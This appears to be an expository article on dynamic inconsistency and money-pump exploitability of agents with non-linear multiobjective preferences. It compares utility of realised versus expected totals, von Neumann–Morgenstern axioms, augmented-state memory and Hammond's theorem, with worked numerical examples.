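# Dynamic Inconsistency and Exploitability of Agents with Non-Linear Multiobjective Preferences

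## Background: several objectives, non-linear trade-offs and choice over time

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it plans a course of action and later prefers to depart from it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. An agent is exploitable if someone who knows its preferences can get it to pay, through choices it makes willingly, for something it could have had for free. Decision theorists use both properties to test whether a set of preferences is rational.

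Both tests bear on agents that pursue several objectives at once. A traffic controller wants short delays and high throughput, and a hospital wants good outcomes for many patients who compete for the same beds. The simplest way to trade off such objectives is to give each a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Many trade-offs that people care about are non-linear and don't fit this method. Someone who wants fairness will look mainly at whoever is doing worst, and someone who wants safety may insist on a minimum level of it before anything else counts. People have long suspected that an agent that makes non-linear trade-offs cannot stick to its own plans, or cannot protect itself from a clever trader.

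### Decisions with vector rewards

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives the agent a number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A policy is Markovian if it depends on the current state but not on how the agent got there, and stationary if it is the same at every time step. The agent usually aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which a discount factor shrinks later rewards.

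*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) starts from the classical result that, in infinite-horizon problems, there is always an optimal policy that is Markovian, stationary and deterministic. The result depends on additivity: the reward an agent has already collected adds the same constant to every possible future, so it cannot change which future is best.

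In the multiobjective version the reward is a vector with one entry per objective. A reward of (4,0) is four units of the first objective and none of the second, and rewards add up entry by entry. One total Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Where neither dominates, as with (4,0) and (0,4), the vectors alone do not settle which is better. That takes a utility function u, also called a scalarisation function, which turns a vector into a single score. Four common kinds rank the same three vectors quite differently:

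| Rule for u | (4,4) | (8,2) | (12,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Minimum | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Threshold: the first amount if the second is at least 2, otherwise 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

A weighted sum cannot always reproduce the choices of the other rules, whatever its weights. Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner of mining equipment who can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a little of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients. If the sites yield, for example, (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), then for any weights that sum to one, one of the single-mineral sites scores at least 5 and the mixed site scores 4. So no weighted sum picks the mixed site, but the minimum does.

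Preferences like the owner's are non-linear in the sense used here, meaning that no weighted sum of the objectives can represent them, even after an increasing transformation. A curved formula is not enough to make preferences non-linear. For example, the square of the sum of two positive amounts is a curved function, but it ranks vectors exactly as the sum does.

### Where to apply u

Choosing u does not finish the job, because an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world can apply it at different points. Write **r**ₜ for the reward vector at step t and E for the average over possible runs, and leave out discounting. The agent can maximise any of these:

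- the utility of each step's reward, $E\left[\sum_t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$
- the utility of realised totals, $E\left[u\left(\sum_t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$
- the utility of expected totals, $u\left(E\left[\sum_t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right)$

Researchers call the utility of realised totals "expected scalarised return" (ESR) and the utility of expected totals "scalarised expected return" (SER). According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), SER is the more common criterion in multiobjective reinforcement learning, while ESR is more common in game theory.

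*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of each place to apply u. When a car hits things, the risk of injury climbs steeply with the force of the impact, and a series of light knocks is not equivalent to one heavy crash, so u should apply to each step. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and cares about how it turns out, so u should apply to the realised total. A firm that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about its average power use, throughput and latency, so u should apply to the expected total.

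The two criteria can give different values for the same random reward. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) build an example around a reward that is (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, with u as the minimum of the two objectives. If we consider that reward by itself, every run ends with 0 on one objective, so the expected utility of the realised totals is 0. The expected total is (2,2), which has a utility of 2.

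A weighted sum produces no such gap. With weights a and b, the two possible runs score 4a and 4b, which average to 2a + 2b, the same as the score of the expected total (2,2). This holds generally because weighted sums and averages are both linear, so the order in which they are taken does not matter. For the same reason, the score of a total is the sum of the scores of its steps, so all three criteria agree.

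With a non-linear u, the criteria can still disagree when rewards are certain, because the additivity behind the classical result no longer holds. If u is the minimum of the two objectives, an agent that receives (4,0) and then (0,4) scores 0 at each step, but its total of (4,4) scores 4. Roijers and colleagues get the same effect from a function that measures the shortfall from an ideal point, which they set at (3,3). Rewards of (0,3) and (3,0) score −1.515 each, while their sum equals the ideal point and scores 0.

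These differences change which action the agent chooses. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, scoring totals by Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the amounts, which ranks vectors in the same order as their geometric mean. Totals of (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9) reproduce the paper's scores. Whatever the weights, a weighted sum is highest for either (9,1) or (1,9). The utility of realised totals is highest for (4,4), which scores log 16 against log 9 for the other two. The utility of expected totals is highest when the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between (9,1) and (1,9), because the expected total is then (5,5), which scores log 25.

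When an agent scores the realised totals of each run and averages the scores, the shape of u expresses an attitude to risk as well as a trade-off between objectives. For example, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank vectors in the same order, so an agent that scores expected totals would behave identically with either. An agent that scores realised totals might behave differently with each, as it would if it had to choose between (4,4) for sure and an even chance of (1,1) or (9,9). With the geometric mean, it would prefer the gamble, whose average score is 5, to the sure option, which scores 4. With the sum of logarithms, it would prefer the sure option, because the gamble's average score is log 9 and the sure option scores log 16.

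### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice under risk, and its best-known foundation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms, which in words come to this:

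- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after the agent mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

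Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The assignment is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem makes the value of a lottery linear in the probabilities, but it does not restrict how an outcome's score depends on the amounts of each objective. For example, an outcome of (4,4) may score 4 and an outcome of (12,0) may score 0. Deriving a weighted sum of objectives from the four axioms requires further premises, such as those of John Harsanyi's theorem on combining several utilities into one.

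An agent that averages u over realised totals therefore satisfies the axioms whatever the shape of u, because the outcome is the total vector and u is the number assigned to it. An agent that applies u to the expected total still satisfies completeness and transitivity, because it ranks every lottery by a score, but it violates independence. If u is the minimum, (4,0) and (0,4) both score 0. Independence then implies that an even chance of one or the other is no better than either, but this agent scores it 2. A threshold can also break continuity. If the agent applies the threshold rule from the table to expected totals, any chance of (12,0) in place of (8,2), however small, lowers the expected second amount below 2 and the score from 8 to 0, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as (4,4).

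Violating independence is not obviously a mistake. In the Allais paradox, introduced by the economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 1% chance of nothing. Replacing a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars with a 66% chance of nothing in both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars or a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, and many of the same people now choose the latter. Independence rules out this switch because the replaced part was common to both options, yet people who switch often see nothing irrational in it. Defenders of the axiom therefore need a further argument, and much of it has come from considering choices made in sequence.

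### Plans, later preferences and money pumps

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it prefers at the start remains the one it prefers at each later point the plan reaches, but usage varies. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), a paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, uses "dynamic consistency" for a property of a system of preferences at different times, and "time-consistency" for the property of a policy that remains optimal as time goes on. The paper distinguishes the two because consistent preferences guarantee a time-consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique. If several plans tie for best at the start, one may turn out worse than another later.

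The stock illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, and who knows that their song will make him want to stay. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a prospect:

- Naive choice is following whatever plan looks best now, without foreseeing later changes of preference; a naive Ulysses sails past unbound and never gets home.
- Sophisticated choice is predicting one's later choices and picking the best plan that one will in fact carry out, which is why Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast.
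- Resolute choice is choosing the best plan at the start and keeping to it, even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

Resolute choice is the controversial one. Its defenders mostly have in mind agents that violate independence, and less so agents like Ulysses, whose tastes change when he hears the Sirens' song. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it makes sense for an agent to choose against its own all-things-considered preference at the time.

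Much of the dispute is about separability, the requirement that choice at a decision point depend only on what can still happen. Peter Hammond calls this requirement consequentialism and uses it as a premise in a well-known argument for expected utility. If the outcome for a multiobjective agent is its final total, "what can still happen" includes rewards the agent already has, since they are part of every total it can still reach. It does not include a prize the agent might have won if an earlier coin toss had gone the other way.

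The other test is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines it as a case where an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. In the opening example, an academic with a job offer considers three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A, because the salary gap is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean 20 dollars to switch to C, 20 to switch to B and 20 to switch back to A, and so ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars less.

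That candidate is myopic and treats each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop at C. But Gustafsson has a version that also exploits a candidate with foresight. The dean first offers to leave the candidate with A for 20 dollars. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate declines that too, C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A less 20 dollars. The candidate prefers A to B by more than 20 dollars, so they pay, even though turning down every offer would have kept A for free.

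An agent with a utility function cannot have circular preferences like these at any one moment, because if A has higher utility than B, and B has higher utility than C, then A has higher utility than C. To pump it, someone must offer trades that exploit a difference between what it prefers before some event, such as a coin toss, and what it prefers after.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* contrasts money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions, with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which does not. Gustafsson's explicit assumptions include separability, the principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free, and the principle that preferences are at fault if they would force a violation of rationality in any possible situation, however unlikely. An agent's designer might care a good deal about how likely such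 a situation is.

### Memory, reversal and loss

People who worry about non-linear agents often conflate properties that can occur separately, such as dependence on history and preference reversal. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that maximises the minimum of its two objectives and arrives at a state having already collected either (5,0) or (3,3). It can now take (4,4) or (0,5). If it has (5,0), it should take (0,5), for a total of (5,5) rather than (9,4). If it has (3,3), it should take (4,4), for a total of (7,7) rather than (3,8). If the agent scores realised totals, it needs a record of past reward alongside the state (an "augmented state") to choose well. But its preferences have not reversed, because it would have chosen the same rule at the start.

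The job candidate, by contrast, loses money in his dealings with the dean even though his preferences stay fixed throughout. A resolute agent may find, halfway through a plan, that a fresh evaluation favours something else, but it loses nothing because it does not act on that evaluation. A policy that depends on history, preferences that reverse over time and vulnerability to exploitation are therefore different things, and evidence of one is not by itself evidence of another. For an agent that cares most about whichever objective is doing worst, the question is which of the three its non-linearity produces, and whether the answer depends on where it applies u.

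## Utility of realised totals: the view that the agent needs memory, not linearity

An agent that scores realised totals satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms whatever the shape of its utility function u, so caring most about the worst-off objective should not make its plans inconsistent. The inconsistencies that people associate with non-linear agents must then have another cause, most likely forgetting. An agent with a non-linear u goes wrong if it evaluates its options as though it had received nothing so far.

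### Why the best plan stays best

Write h for what has happened up to some step, **c**(h) for the total reward vector the agent has collected by then, and **G** for the total it will collect afterwards. The agent's score for a plan π is the average of u over final totals, and we can group that average by history:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\;E\left[u(\mathbf{c}(h)+\mathbf{G})\mid h,\pi\right]$$

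The agent never reaches a point at which it strictly prefers to abandon the plan that was best at the start. To see why, suppose π is the best plan at the start, but at some history h, which π reaches with probability P(h) > 0, the agent strictly prefers to continue with a different plan σ. The agent judges continuations by the average of u(**c**(h) + **G**), so σ must beat π at h by some amount d > 0. A plan that follows π but switches to σ after h reaches h with the same probability and does equally well when h is not reached. Its value at the start is therefore V(π) + P(h)d, which is higher than V(π) and contradicts the assumption that π was the best plan.

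The proof assumes nothing about the shape of u, and it also holds for endless runs if the expected scores are finite. It requires the score to be a probability-weighted sum over histories, so that improving one branch improves the whole, and it requires the agent to keep **c**(h) in its later evaluations. Under these two conditions, the agent's later preferences never conflict with its earlier ones, so naive, sophisticated and resolute choice all lead to equally good plans.

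When utility is non-linear in realised totals, past rewards affect how good the remaining options are, so counting them is not the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to count costs that make no such difference. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances every day for 30 days, and treats each worker's exposure as a separate objective. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56. The utility function for the month falls most steeply around a total of 400 units, which the least skilled worker would reach in just over a week on that task. Ignoring the doses so far when drawing up each day's schedule would not make the employer more rational.

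### What the agent has to remember

Vamplew and Foale illustrate the value of memory with a two-step problem. In the first step, the agent receives (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. If u is the minimum of the two totals, an agent that remembers its first reward chooses the other one and finishes every run with (4,4), a utility of 4.

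An agent whose policy depends only on the state can't do this, because the state is the same whichever reward came first. If it picks (0,4) with probability q, it scores 4 with probability q after starting with (4,0), and with probability 1 − q after starting with (0,4). Its average score is ½ × 4q + ½ × 4(1 − q), which is 2 for every q, so randomising doesn't help.

The usual remedy is to augment the state with a record of past rewards. This record doesn't have to cover the whole history, since u depends only on the total. A policy that is history-dependent in the original problem is Markovian in the augmented one, so whether a policy counts as Markovian depends partly on how the designer describes the environment. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies with such a record are also fairer than stationary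 policies without one.

Kim and colleagues show that the augmented problem is an ordinary one with a single reward. At each step they pay the agent the change in the utility of its running total:

$$\tilde r_t = u(\mathbf{c}_t+\mathbf{r}_t)-u(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

When we add these scalar rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the utility of the final total. In Vamplew and Foale's problem, an agent that starts with (4,0) gets a scalar reward of 0. It then gets 4 if it takes (0,4), and 0 if it takes (4,0) again. Standard algorithms can maximise the expected sum of these rewards because the non-linearity is now inside the reward. If u is a weighted sum, the running total cancels out, so the record is redundant.

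With discounting, the best action can depend on the time step as well as on the state and the running total, because later rewards add less to the total. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent has a discounted total of (1,0), and its last choice is between (0,4) and (1.5,1.5). One step into the run, these rewards are worth (0,3.6) and (1.35,1.35). The minimum of the final total is then 1 for (0,4) and 1.35 for (1.5,1.5), so the agent should take (1.5,1.5). Ten steps in, with the same state and running total, the rewards are worth only (0,1.39) and (0.52,0.52). The minimums are then 1 and 0.52, so the agent should take (0,4).

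The agent therefore also needs to know how much discounting has built up. For problems with one reward, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) presents a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, some fixed rule based only on the state, the accumulated reward and the current discount factor is optimal.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, include discounting in the agent's record of past rewards, and their method handles vector rewards. The agent keeps a "stock". After each step, it adds the new reward to the stock and divides the result by the discount factor, so old rewards grow instead of new ones shrinking. The method relies on the agent's preferences staying the same when all amounts shrink in proportion. The minimum satisfies this condition, because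 cutting every amount by a tenth cuts the minimum by a tenth, but a threshold does not, because the same cut can push an amount below the required level.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need a record. Vamplew and Foale point out that this is so if it always reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward, as when only the last step of a run gives any reward. The shape of u can also make the record unnecessary. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the assumption involved. If an agent's preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can always define a reward as the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on the whole history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, which implies that an agent that prefers A to B still does when the same step comes before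 both.

Few utility functions over totals meet that requirement. The agent can ignore the past in every environment only if what it already has merely shifts and rescales its scores, which means that

$$u(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{x})=a(\mathbf{c})+b(\mathbf{c})\,u(\mathbf{x}),\qquad b(\mathbf{c})>0$$

Apart from constants, the only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are weighted sums and exponentials of weighted sums, up to shifting and rescaling. Both kinds rank vectors in the same order as some weighted sum. So an agent that scores realised totals with a continuous u and has non-linear preferences, in the sense used here, will need memory in at least some environments.

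Roijers and colleagues warn that giving the agent memory, by adding the reward history to the state, can enlarge the problem so much that it becomes intractable. This is a reason to expect real agents to approximate, but the computational difficulty has no bearing on whether the preferences are coherent.

### How forgetting reverses a preference

Consider an agent that knows it will receive (4,0) and will then choose between (0,4) and (1.5,1.5). Its u is again the minimum.

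| What the agent scores | (0,4) | (1.5,1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The final total, including the (4,0) | 4 | 1.5 |
| The new reward alone | 0 | 1.5 |

At the start, the agent plans to take (0,4). If it has lost its record by the time it chooses, it prefers (1.5,1.5). Its preference has reversed, although u is the same function throughout.

A trader can exploit an agent that maximises the smaller of its two totals but forgets what it has already received. Suppose the agent is due to receive (4,0) and then (1.5,1.5), for a total of (5.5,1.5). Before the run begins, the trader offers to replace the (1.5,1.5) with (0,4), for a fee of 0.1 on each objective. The agent accepts, since its minimum would rise from 1.5 to 3.9. Once the agent has received and forgotten the (4,0), the trader offers to change the (0,4) back into (1.5,1.5) for the same fee. The agent now compares a minimum of 0 with a minimum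 of 1.4, and accepts again. It ends up with (5.3,1.3), when it could have had (5.5,1.5) by refusing both offers.

This pump works only if the agent is naive and u is non-linear. An agent that foresaw its own forgetting would turn down the opening trade. A linear agent with weights of ½ and ½ scores (0,4) half a unit above (1.5,1.5) whether or not it counts the (4,0), so forgetting does it no harm. Non-linearity therefore contributes to the exploit by making forgetting dangerous. But a non-linear agent that keeps its record takes the (0,4) and has no reason to trade it back.

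### White's alternating policy

Randomness has played a part in the need for memory so far, but it isn't essential. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. There is one state, and at every step the agent chooses among three actions, which pay (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). The run never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives at every step is worth ten times its amount, which gives the following totals:

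| Policy | Discounted total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Always (3,0) | (30,0) | 0 |
| Always (0,3) | (0,30) | 0 |
| Always (1,1) | (10,10) | 10 |
| Alternate (3,0) and (0,3) | (15.79,14.21) | 14.21 |

The alternating agent collects 3 units of the first objective every other step, and each of these rewards is worth 0.81 times the one before. They add up to 3/(1 − 0.81), or 15.79. Rewards in the second objective come one step later, so they add up to 0.9 times as much, or 14.21. Alternating gives more of both objectives than always choosing (1,1), and Roijers and colleagues show that this holds for any discount factor above 0.5. If u is the minimum, alternating also beats the other two deterministic stationary policies, which both score 0.

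A stationary policy that randomises does worse than alternating. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between (3,0) and (0,3), its expected total is (15,15), but individual runs are lopsided. The minimum of the realised total averages about 12.2, which is better than 10 but worse than the 14.21 that alternating guarantees.

Now suppose the agent restarts its plan at every step. The plan is to alternate, starting with (3,0), so the agent takes (3,0). This returns it to the only state, with no record of having moved, so it restarts the plan and takes (3,0) again. It does this at every step and ends up with a total of (30,0), whose minimum is 0.

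The restarted agent is indifferent between an alternating plan that begins with (3,0) and one that begins with (0,3), because both have the same minimum. It keeps repeating the same choice only if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties or slightly favours the first objective. A record of past rewards removes the tie. Once the agent has received (3,0), switching to (0,3) leads to a minimum of 14.21, while starting the alternation again with (3,0) leads to 12.79.

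The example also shows that an agent can need its record even in a fully deterministic environment. Vamplew and Foale list such environments among the cases where the accumulated reward is always the same in a given state, but in White's environment the agent keeps returning to the same state with different totals.

An agent with a single objective can have the same problem. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. The risky one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each round counts a quarter as much as the round before. The agent's u is exponential, which makes it wary of large risks and nearly indifferent to small ones, so its best plan is to take the cautious gamble in the first round and the risky one in every later round.

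If the agent forgets how much discounting has built up, it treats every round as the first and stays cautious forever. Judged by the agent's preferences at the start, that policy is equivalent to a certain reward of about 1.53, compared with 1.64 for the best plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the best plan is time-inconsistent only within the class of policies that depend solely on the current state. Once the state includes a record of the accumulated discounting, the plan follows a fixed rule.

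### Agents that cannot see their rewards

A designer can easily make an agent lose track of its past rewards by accident. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent no longer needs rewards once training is over and its policy is fixed, so the designer can remove the equipment that measured them. Vamplew and Foale point out that this isn't true of an agent with an augmented state. Even after training, it needs reward signals for as long as it operates, because it has to keep its running total up to date.

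In a video game or in online trading, the agent can still observe its reward signals after deployment. This is often harder for robots. Researchers who train them to fold clothes or handle fluids may use thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers to work out the rewards, and these may be too expensive to install where the robot will work. An agent trained in a simulator may have learned from internal variables that nobody can measure in a physical system. Even where the sensors are present, they can fail, and the agent then can't follow its policy even though it can still see its surroundings.

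Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions in place of the missing signals. They extend their two-step problem to show why the designer can't just add such a model at the end. The agent now starts by choosing between two routes. The random route gives (4,0) or (0,4) and then a choice of second reward, as before, while the safe route gives a guaranteed total of (3,3). The random route is better if the agent can see its rewards, because it then scores 4 every time, but otherwise it averages 2 and the safe route is better.

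A policy learned with visible rewards will take the random route. After deployment, the reward model outputs its average prediction of (2,2), a total that never occurs and that the agent never encountered in training. Vamplew and Foale conclude that a designer who knows the rewards will be missing should train the agent on the model's predictions from the start.

That works in their example but isn't safe in general, at least if the predictions also replace the true rewards when the agent scores its totals. Suppose the second step of the random route also offered (1.5,1.5). The model would predict a total of (3.5,3.5), which beats the safe route's score of 3. The true total would be (5.5,1.5) or (1.5,5.5), either of which scores 1.5. An agent that scores realised totals can't replace an unknown total with its average, because u of the average isn't the average of u. It needs to track the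 probability of each possible total.

None of this makes the agent inconsistent. The best plan changes because the agent has less information, as it would for any agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent knows from the start what it will be able to observe, the consistency proof still applies. We only have to let h stand for what the agent has observed and average u over the totals it might have collected.

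### Whether a trader can exploit the agent

The consistency proof also implies that an agent that keeps its record can avoid money pumps. Suppose the agent knows in advance which trades a trader will offer, and that by refusing them all it could keep for free what it would otherwise end up paying for. Refusing then leads to the same totals without the fees. If u is strictly increasing, meaning that more of any objective with no less of the others always scores higher, refusing has a higher expected score than paying. The agent therefore won't choose a plan in which it pays, and it won't later come to prefer one.

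The minimum isn't strictly increasing. An agent with (8,4) scores 4 and would still score 4 after giving away three units of the first objective for nothing. Because it is indifferent to doing so, a trader might take whatever it holds in surplus. Adding a small multiple of the sum of the objectives to u solves the problem, and the shortfall function that Roijers and colleagues use includes such a term for the same reason. Every loss then lowers the agent's utility, but the agent still gives most weight to the objective that is doing worst.

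With that adjustment, the agent's policy depends on history, but its preferences don't reverse and a trader can't exploit it. It sometimes turns down an option that offers more of every objective on average. For example, it would take (4,4) for sure over an even chance of (10,0) or (0,10), even though the gamble's expected total is (5,5). But that is not a certain loss, since the gamble always leaves it with nothing on one objective.

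## Utility of expected totals: the case that such an agent can be exploited

The consistency proof for realised totals works because improving one branch improves the whole plan. An agent that scores expected totals averages over all histories first and applies u only once, at the end:

$$V(\pi)=u\left(\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\;E\left[\mathbf{c}(h)+\mathbf{G}\mid h,\pi\right]\right)$$

For this agent, the value of a branch depends on what would have happened in the others. Suppose u takes the minimum of the two expected totals, and a fair coin decides between two branches. A plan that brings (0,4) on heads scores 2 if tails would bring (4,0), but 0 if tails would also bring (0,4). Once the coin has landed, the other branch can no longer happen, and the agent may no longer have a reason to follow the plan. Critics argue that a trader can exploit this to cause the agent a certain loss, and that a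 better memory wouldn't protect it.

### Preferring a coin toss to either result

If u is the minimum, the agent strictly prefers a fair toss between (4,0) and (0,4) to either result, even though it is certain to end up with one of them. The same is true for any u and any equally good vectors **x** and **y** whose average is better. This violates independence, which requires that if **x** and **y** are equally good and each is mixed equally with **y**, the two mixtures must be equally good too. Mixing **y** with itself changes nothing, so a fair toss between **x** and **y** must be exactly as good as **y**.

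If the average is worse, the violation is reversed. An agent that scores expected totals by the larger of the two amounts gives 4 to both (4,0) and (0,4), but only 2 to the toss, whose expected totals are (2,2).

If u is continuous, only weighted sums avoid both kinds of violation. The agent cares about a lottery only through its expected total, and the expected total of a mixture is the corresponding average of the expected totals. So if the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, its ranking of vectors does too: if **x** is better than **y**, then p**x** + (1 − p)**z** is better than p**y** + (1 − p)**z** for any third vector **z** and any p above 0. Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed in 1953 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds for anything that one can mix in proportions, which includes vectors. Applied to vectors, it gives a score that is linear in the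 amounts, in other words a weighted sum plus a constant. Since u must rank vectors in the same order,

$$u(\mathbf{x})=g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad g\ \text{strictly increasing}$$

Conversely, an agent with a u of this form satisfies independence, because it ranks lotteries by the weighted sum of their expected totals, which equals the expected weighted sum. An agent that applies a continuous u with non-linear preferences to expected totals therefore always violates independence.

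Constraints on expected totals cause the same problem, as Bowling and colleagues show for an agent that maximises the first expected reward while keeping the second at or above zero. Suppose the agent can have (1,0) or (3,−1). It takes (1,0) because (3,−1) breaks the constraint. If we replace each option with an equal chance of that option or (0,1), the expected totals become (0.5,0.5) and (1.5,0). Both meet the constraint, so the agent switches to the second option.

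Strict priority is an exception. An agent that compares expected totals on the first objective, and uses the second only to break ties, satisfies independence, because mixing the same third lottery into both options in equal proportion never changes which has the higher expected total on either objective. Its preferences violate continuity, so no weighted sum or other numerical u represents them.

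### Hammond's theorem

Violating independence at a single moment costs the agent nothing. Peter Hammond's argument, first published in 1988, connects the axiom to choices made in sequence. It concerns decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and which end in consequences. A rule specifies which options are acceptable at each choice point. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states three premises about this rule:

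- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree whose consequences are of the relevant kind.
- Consistency: the rule recommends the same options at a choice point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, however differently the trees branch.

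Many later writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability, which Hammond calls "consistency". Sarin and Wakker (1994) point this out in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, and add that Hammond's "consequentialism" combines dynamic consistency with the requirement that differently drawn trees be equivalent. In the terminology now usual, the theorem derives independence from dynamic consistency and separability, and assumes that the order of choices and chance events does not matter in itself.

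The derivation of independence takes four steps. Let p, q and r be lotteries and α a probability above 0.

1. Offer the agent a simple choice between p and q, and suppose it takes p.
2. Put the same choice behind a chance event. With probability α the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it receives r. By consistency, it still takes p if it gets to choose, because what lies ahead is the same as in step 1.
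3. The agent's behaviour in this tree therefore produces the lottery αp + (1 − α)r, although αq + (1 − α)r was also available.
4. Now have the agent choose between those two compound lotteries before the chance event. The same lotteries are available as in the previous tree, so by consequentialism it takes αp + (1 − α)r.

The agent still prefers p to q when each is mixed with r, as independence requires. Similar trees show that the agent's choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking.

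An agent that applies the minimum to expected totals fails this test. Let p be (1,1), q be (4,0) and r be (0,4), and suppose a fair coin gives the agent a choice between p and q on heads, and r on tails. In a simple choice, the agent takes p, which scores 1, over q, which scores 0. By consistency it must also take p after heads, which gives the whole plan an expected total of (0.5,2.5) and a score of 0.5. But if it chooses before the toss, it takes q on heads, because the expected total is then (2,2), which scores 2.

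Hammond calls the consistency premise "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a choice point faces only what lies ahead. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) presents the theory as a way to avoid foreseeable mistakes, as opposed to bad luck. His model for such a mistake is an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for 2,134.56 dollars is tempted to order it with a radio for 2,228.41 dollars, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend 93.85 dollars on a radio. In Hammond's view, an agent makes the same sort of mistake if its choice between (1,1) and (4,0) depends on whether it chooses before or after the toss.

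Sarin and Wakker derive independence from much less than the earlier proof, which could be criticised for relying on behaviour in every conceivable tree. Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on the weather (warm or cold) and the crowd (big or small). An analyst can draw the tree with either event first, then "fold it back" by replacing each later event with a sure outcome that the vendor finds equally good. Sarin and Wakker prove that if both orders must give the same answer as looking at all four combinations at once, the vendor's preferences satisfy independence. Their proof needs only the four combinations, with no given probabilities, and it extends to vector outcomes.

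An agent that scores expected totals can't fold back in this way. If its utility is the minimum of the two totals, (4,0) and (0,4) are each as good as (0,0). But if the agent replaced both results of a fair coin toss between them with (0,0), it would value the toss at 0 instead of 2, because the replacement discards the information about which objective each result serves.

### What the theorem leaves open

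An agent that maximises the expected minimum of its realised totals satisfies all of Hammond's premises, so the theorem does not require utility to be linear in the objectives. Hammond points out that the three premises alone do not yield expected utility, because they also allow a lexicographic ranking that first maximises the probability of the best consequence and considers other consequences only to break ties. To exclude such rankings, Hammond adds a premise that acceptable behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities.

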